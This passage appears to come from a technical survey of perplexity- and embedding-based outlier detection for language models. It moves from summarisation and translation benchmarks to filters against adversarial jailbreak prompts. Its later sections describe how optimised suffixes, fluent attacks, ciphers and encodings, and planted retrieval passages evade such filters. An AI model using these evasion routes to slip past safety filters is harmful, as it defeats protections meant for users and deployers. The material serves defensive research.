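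Detecting a background shift is not always useful. The classifier trained on short film reviews was 93.8% accurate on its own data and 94.4% accurate on reviews of businesses, so a perplexity threshold would have rejected inputs that the classifier handled well. But the SNLI classifier's accuracy fell from 90.1% on its own data to 67.5% on RTE, and perplexity gave the better warning in that case.

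The evidence on semantic shifts is more limited. It covers only two pairs, and the topics in the news pair overlap. Even a simple word-count classifier trained on the outliers reached only 0.720 on the news pair. Neither perplexity (0.535) nor confidence (0.637) detected film reviews that annotators had minimally edited to reverse the verdict.

### Models that summarise and translate

A model that writes text in response to an input can assign a probability to both the input and its own output. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) tested the perplexity of the output given the input. This score is closer to a classifier's confidence than to Bishop's density, because it measures how predictable the output is under the model.

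They used a summariser fine-tuned on BBC articles and an English–French translator. As an alternative to perplexity, they scored each text by its embedding:

1. Average the vectors in the network's last layer over all tokens of the text, to get one vector z.
2. Fit a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ to these vectors for the training data, and compute the Mahalanobis distance (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ).
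3. Fit a second Gaussian to a broad collection of web text and compute the same distance from it.
4. Subtract the second distance from the first. A high result suggests an outlier.

The Mahalanobis distance is twice the negative log-density of a Gaussian, up to a constant, so the last step forms a likelihood ratio on features. The table gives AUROCs, and the embedding scores are computed from the input.

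| Task | Outliers | Output perplexity | Distance | Distance minus background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | CNN and Daily Mail articles | 0.424 | 0.651 | 0.828 |
| Summaries | Articles from 38 publications | 0.665 | 0.799 | 0.930 |
| Summaries | Reddit stories | 0.909 | 0.974 | 0.998 |
| Translation | Software texts | 0.343 | 0.828 | 0.959 |
| Translation | Medical texts | 0.363 | 0.704 | 0.840 |
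| Translation | Legal texts | 0.392 | 0.511 | 0.389 |

Perplexity scores were inverted on four of these six sets, while the corrected distance failed only on legal texts. Those texts shared more single words with the training data than any other test set, and the translator handled them well, so failing to flag them may do little harm.

The summariser often produced "All images are copyrighted" as its summary of a CNN article. A stock sentence like this is easy to predict once it has begun, which suggests that a useless summary can have low perplexity.

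Perplexity remained useful for judging summary quality on familiar inputs. People rated the summaries from 1 to 5, and Ren, Luo and colleagues used Kendall's τ to measure how well each score's ranking agreed with the human ratings (0 means no relation and 1 means full agreement). Perplexity had a τ of 0.256 on BBC articles but only 0.068 on transcripts of casual dialogues. The corrected distance for the output was weak on the familiar inputs instead, with a τ of 0.053 on BBC articles.

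On familiar and unfamiliar documents combined, perplexity reached 0.300, the distance 0.385, and the sum of their percentile ranks 0.415. The two scores therefore complement each other, much as softmax entropy and feature density did for images.

### The ratio of a fine-tuned model to its base

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, correct the likelihood of the input itself. Most specialised language models start from a general base model, which can serve as the reference:

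S(x) = p_base(x) / p_tuned(x)

A high S suggests an outlier, because fine-tuning has done little to make that text more probable. Using likelihood alone amounts to assuming that outliers are uniformly distributed, which for text would mean random typing. Real outliers are usually sensible language on another subject, which a base model describes far better than a uniform distribution does. The background models for images and genomes serve the same purpose but need separate training, whereas many users already have both the base and fine-tuned language models.

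The table gives AUROCs for Llama 2 with seven billion parameters, fine-tuned only on the in-distribution texts.

| Fine-tuned on | Outliers | Likelihood | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | Short film reviews (SST-2) | 0.008 | 1.000 |
| Newsgroup posts | Long film reviews (IMDB) | 0.755 | 1.000 |
| Requests to a voice assistant (SNIPS) | Two withheld kinds of request | 0.912 | 0.993 |
| Requests to an assistant, 150 kinds (CLINC150) | Requests of no known kind | 0.821 | 0.917 |
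| Ordinary Enron emails | Spam | 0.721 | 0.991 |
| Ordinary text messages | Spam | 0.960 | 0.866 |

The 0.008 in the first row is mostly due to length, since newsgroup posts are much longer than the short reviews. Perplexity would be a fairer baseline, as it corrected the same kind of failure for Arora and colleagues.

The ratio also depends on length, because it adds up a small gain on each token. Suppose fine-tuning saves 0.3 bits per token on familiar text and 0.05 on outliers. A 300-token familiar post then has a log-ratio of −90 bits and a 20-token outlier has −1 bit, so length helps to separate them. If the familiar texts have 10 tokens and the outliers 100, the log-ratios are −3 and −5 bits, and the outliers look more familiar. Dividing by the number of tokens would correct the order.

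Likelihood detected spam text messages better than the ratio did. Spammers misspell words deliberately, and Andi Zhang and colleagues suggest that this breaks the assumption that outliers are natural language. The base model also gives the misspellings low probability, so taking the ratio cancels the signal that likelihood uses to detect spam. When they fine-tuned the reference model on examples of spam, the ratio's AUROC rose to 1.000, but that requires knowing the outliers in advance.

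Earlier work with GPT-2 found that the ratio performed worse than a detector based on contrastive training. Andi Zhang and colleagues attribute this to GPT-2's small size, but their own results do not improve steadily with scale. With 13 billion parameters instead of seven billion, the AUROC was 0.915 on CLINC150 and fell to 0.810 on text messages. A method that also used CLINC150's class labels reached 0.982.

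Short questions were even harder to identify as outliers. For a Llama 2 model specialised in mathematics, the ratio had an AUROC of 0.214 when the outliers were general reading-comprehension questions. Andi Zhang and colleagues therefore had the specialised model answer each question, then scored the answer. When asked whether the United States has nuclear power plants, the model calculated that 60% of the states do. Such misplaced arithmetic is easier to recognise as an outlier than the question itself.

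Scoring the answer on its own raised the AUROC to 0.638, and scoring it conditional on the question gave 0.739. For a model specialised in law, with the same outliers, the AUROC was 0.908 for the answer alone and 0.392 for the conditional version. Scoring the answer alone is safer because its AUROC never fell below 0.5 on the reported pairs, although it was not the best method for mathematics.

### Filters for adversarial prompts

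Perplexity can also be used to detect some attacks on chatbots. These attacks add a string of tokens, chosen by an optimisation program, to a request the model would normally refuse. The strings usually look like gibberish and have high perplexity, so a filter can flag them as outliers before the chatbot answers.

Alon and Kamfonas computed GPT-2 perplexities for about 1,400 machine-optimised prompts and 175,000 ordinary ones. Nearly 90% of the optimised prompts had a perplexity above 1,000, but some ordinary prompts scored ten times higher than the optimised ones. Many of these ordinary prompts were very short, while optimised prompts are long because they contain a complete request followed by the optimised string. A small classifier that used both perplexity and length could avoid many false alarms.

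The F2 score used to judge the filters combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flags that are correct, and gives more weight to the share caught. The best threshold on perplexity alone scored 87.2%, and the classifier that also used length scored 94.2%. The classifier caught 355 of the 359 machine-optimised attacks in the test set but none of the 23 written by people. Length is a cue to machine-optimised attacks, so the improvement may not carry over to other kinds.

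A short string added to a long prompt barely changes the average, just as one rare word barely changed the average of the forty-token text. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) therefore also tested a windowed filter, which scores each block of ten tokens separately and flags the prompt if any block exceeds the threshold. They set both thresholds to the highest value found in a collection of harmful requests without added strings.

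With five chat models as scorers, the whole-prompt filter missed at most 1% of the optimised strings and the windowed filter caught them all. On ordinary instructions, the false-alarm rate averaged 6.3% for the whole-prompt filter and 8.9% for the windowed one. The rate depended on the scoring model, ranging from 2.5% to 16% for the windowed filter.

These rates are too high to refuse flagged prompts outright, because attacks are rare and most flagged prompts would be ordinary. Jain and colleagues recommend passing the flagged prompts to other defences instead of discarding them.

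Token-level detectors try to mark the suspicious part of a prompt. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* describes a detector that combines each token's predictability with information from neighbouring tokens, since optimised tokens tend to occur together. The detector compares the language model's probability for each token with a uniform distribution, which applies Bishop's constant-density assumption to individual tokens.

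Perplexity filters miss attacks written in fluent language. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) reports an audit of 3,000 such cases in which the filter raised no alarm at any of five thresholds.

### False alarms and current use

More recent tests have mostly confirmed which ordinary texts perplexity filters wrongly flag. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that a perplexity filter worked extremely well against unreadable strings in tests with Gemini 1.5, but warns of false alarms on code, web addresses and mathematics. The filter adds little computation, because a language model computes the necessary probabilities anyway.

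Genuine specialist writing can have higher perplexity than text planted by an attacker. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) describes a test in which misleading machine-written passages were mixed into the document collections a chatbot searches for its answers. On financial questions, the average perplexity under Llama 2 was 20.1 for genuine passages and 11.4 for planted ones, and the AUROC was 0.197. Flagging low-perplexity passages instead would have removed some of the most reliable passages first. On two general-knowledge collections, the AUROC was 0.548 and 0.760.

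Perplexity works less well for languages that are scarce in the scoring model's training data. The detector in *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026) uses perplexity for another purpose, to recognise machine-written text by how its perplexity changes when the text is shuffled. Replacing its scoring model, GPT-Neo, with the more English-centred GPT-2 made the detector perform worse, particularly on multilingual texts.

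Windowed filters are more likely to raise a false alarm on long prompts, because every window is another chance to exceed the threshold. Suppose each ordinary window of ten tokens has a one in 1,000 chance of exceeding it, independently of the others. A 100-token prompt then triggers the filter 1% of the time, and a 10,000-token document triggers it 63% of the time. A filter for long documents would need a threshold that rises with their length.

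Perplexity can also fail on text that is plainly not ordinary language. Zychlinski and Kainan (2025), in *Broken-Token*, applied five ciphers and encodings to about 20,000 English prompts. The perplexities from small Qwen 3, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 models did not clearly separate the encoded prompts from the originals. The average number of characters per token separated them with over 99% accuracy.

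A tokeniser stores frequent strings as single tokens and breaks unfamiliar ones into short pieces. In one example, a passage of 613 characters takes 128 tokens in English and 294 in cipher. If both versions average 4 bits per token, both have a perplexity of 16, but the English averages 0.8 bits per character and the cipher 1.9. Perplexity thus depends on the unit of text, much as an image's density depends on the choice of coordinates.

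Counting characters per token uses the tokeniser as a crude compressor, much as the image corrections use PNG compression. This method also fails on some kinds of text, and Zychlinski and Kainan needed a second tokeniser to avoid mistaking ordinary Chinese and Arabic for encoded text.

Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, replace perplexity with the entropy of the model's prediction, meaning how uncertain it is about the next token before that token appears. They express each token's entropy as a deviation Z_t from the typical value in the chatbot's fixed instructions, then keep a running total that cannot fall below zero:

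W_t = max(0, W_{t−1} + Z_t)

Ordinary ups and downs tend to cancel out in the running total, while a lasting rise accumulates. For example, a deviation of 0.5 per token brings the total to 10 after 20 tokens. The detector raises an alarm when the total crosses a threshold.

Their test set contained 1,012 optimised prompts and 1,012 ordinary ones. They chose the ordinary prompts to match the perplexities of the more fluent attacks, so whole-prompt perplexity was bound to do no better than chance. With Llama 2, its AUROC was 0.46. The best windowed filter reached 0.74 on F1, a score that weights both kinds of error equally. Flagging every prompt would give 0.67, so this is a modest result. The running total reached an F1 of 0.82 and an AUROC of 0.88. The six chat models in the study are all from 2024 or earlier, so these results may not hold for current ones.

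Alshaalan and Rodrigues also use the running total as a first stage that takes little compute. Only prompts that score above a threshold go on to a guard model, a separate language model that judges whether a prompt is safe. On mostly ordinary traffic, this cut calls to the guard model by 17–22% without reducing detection.
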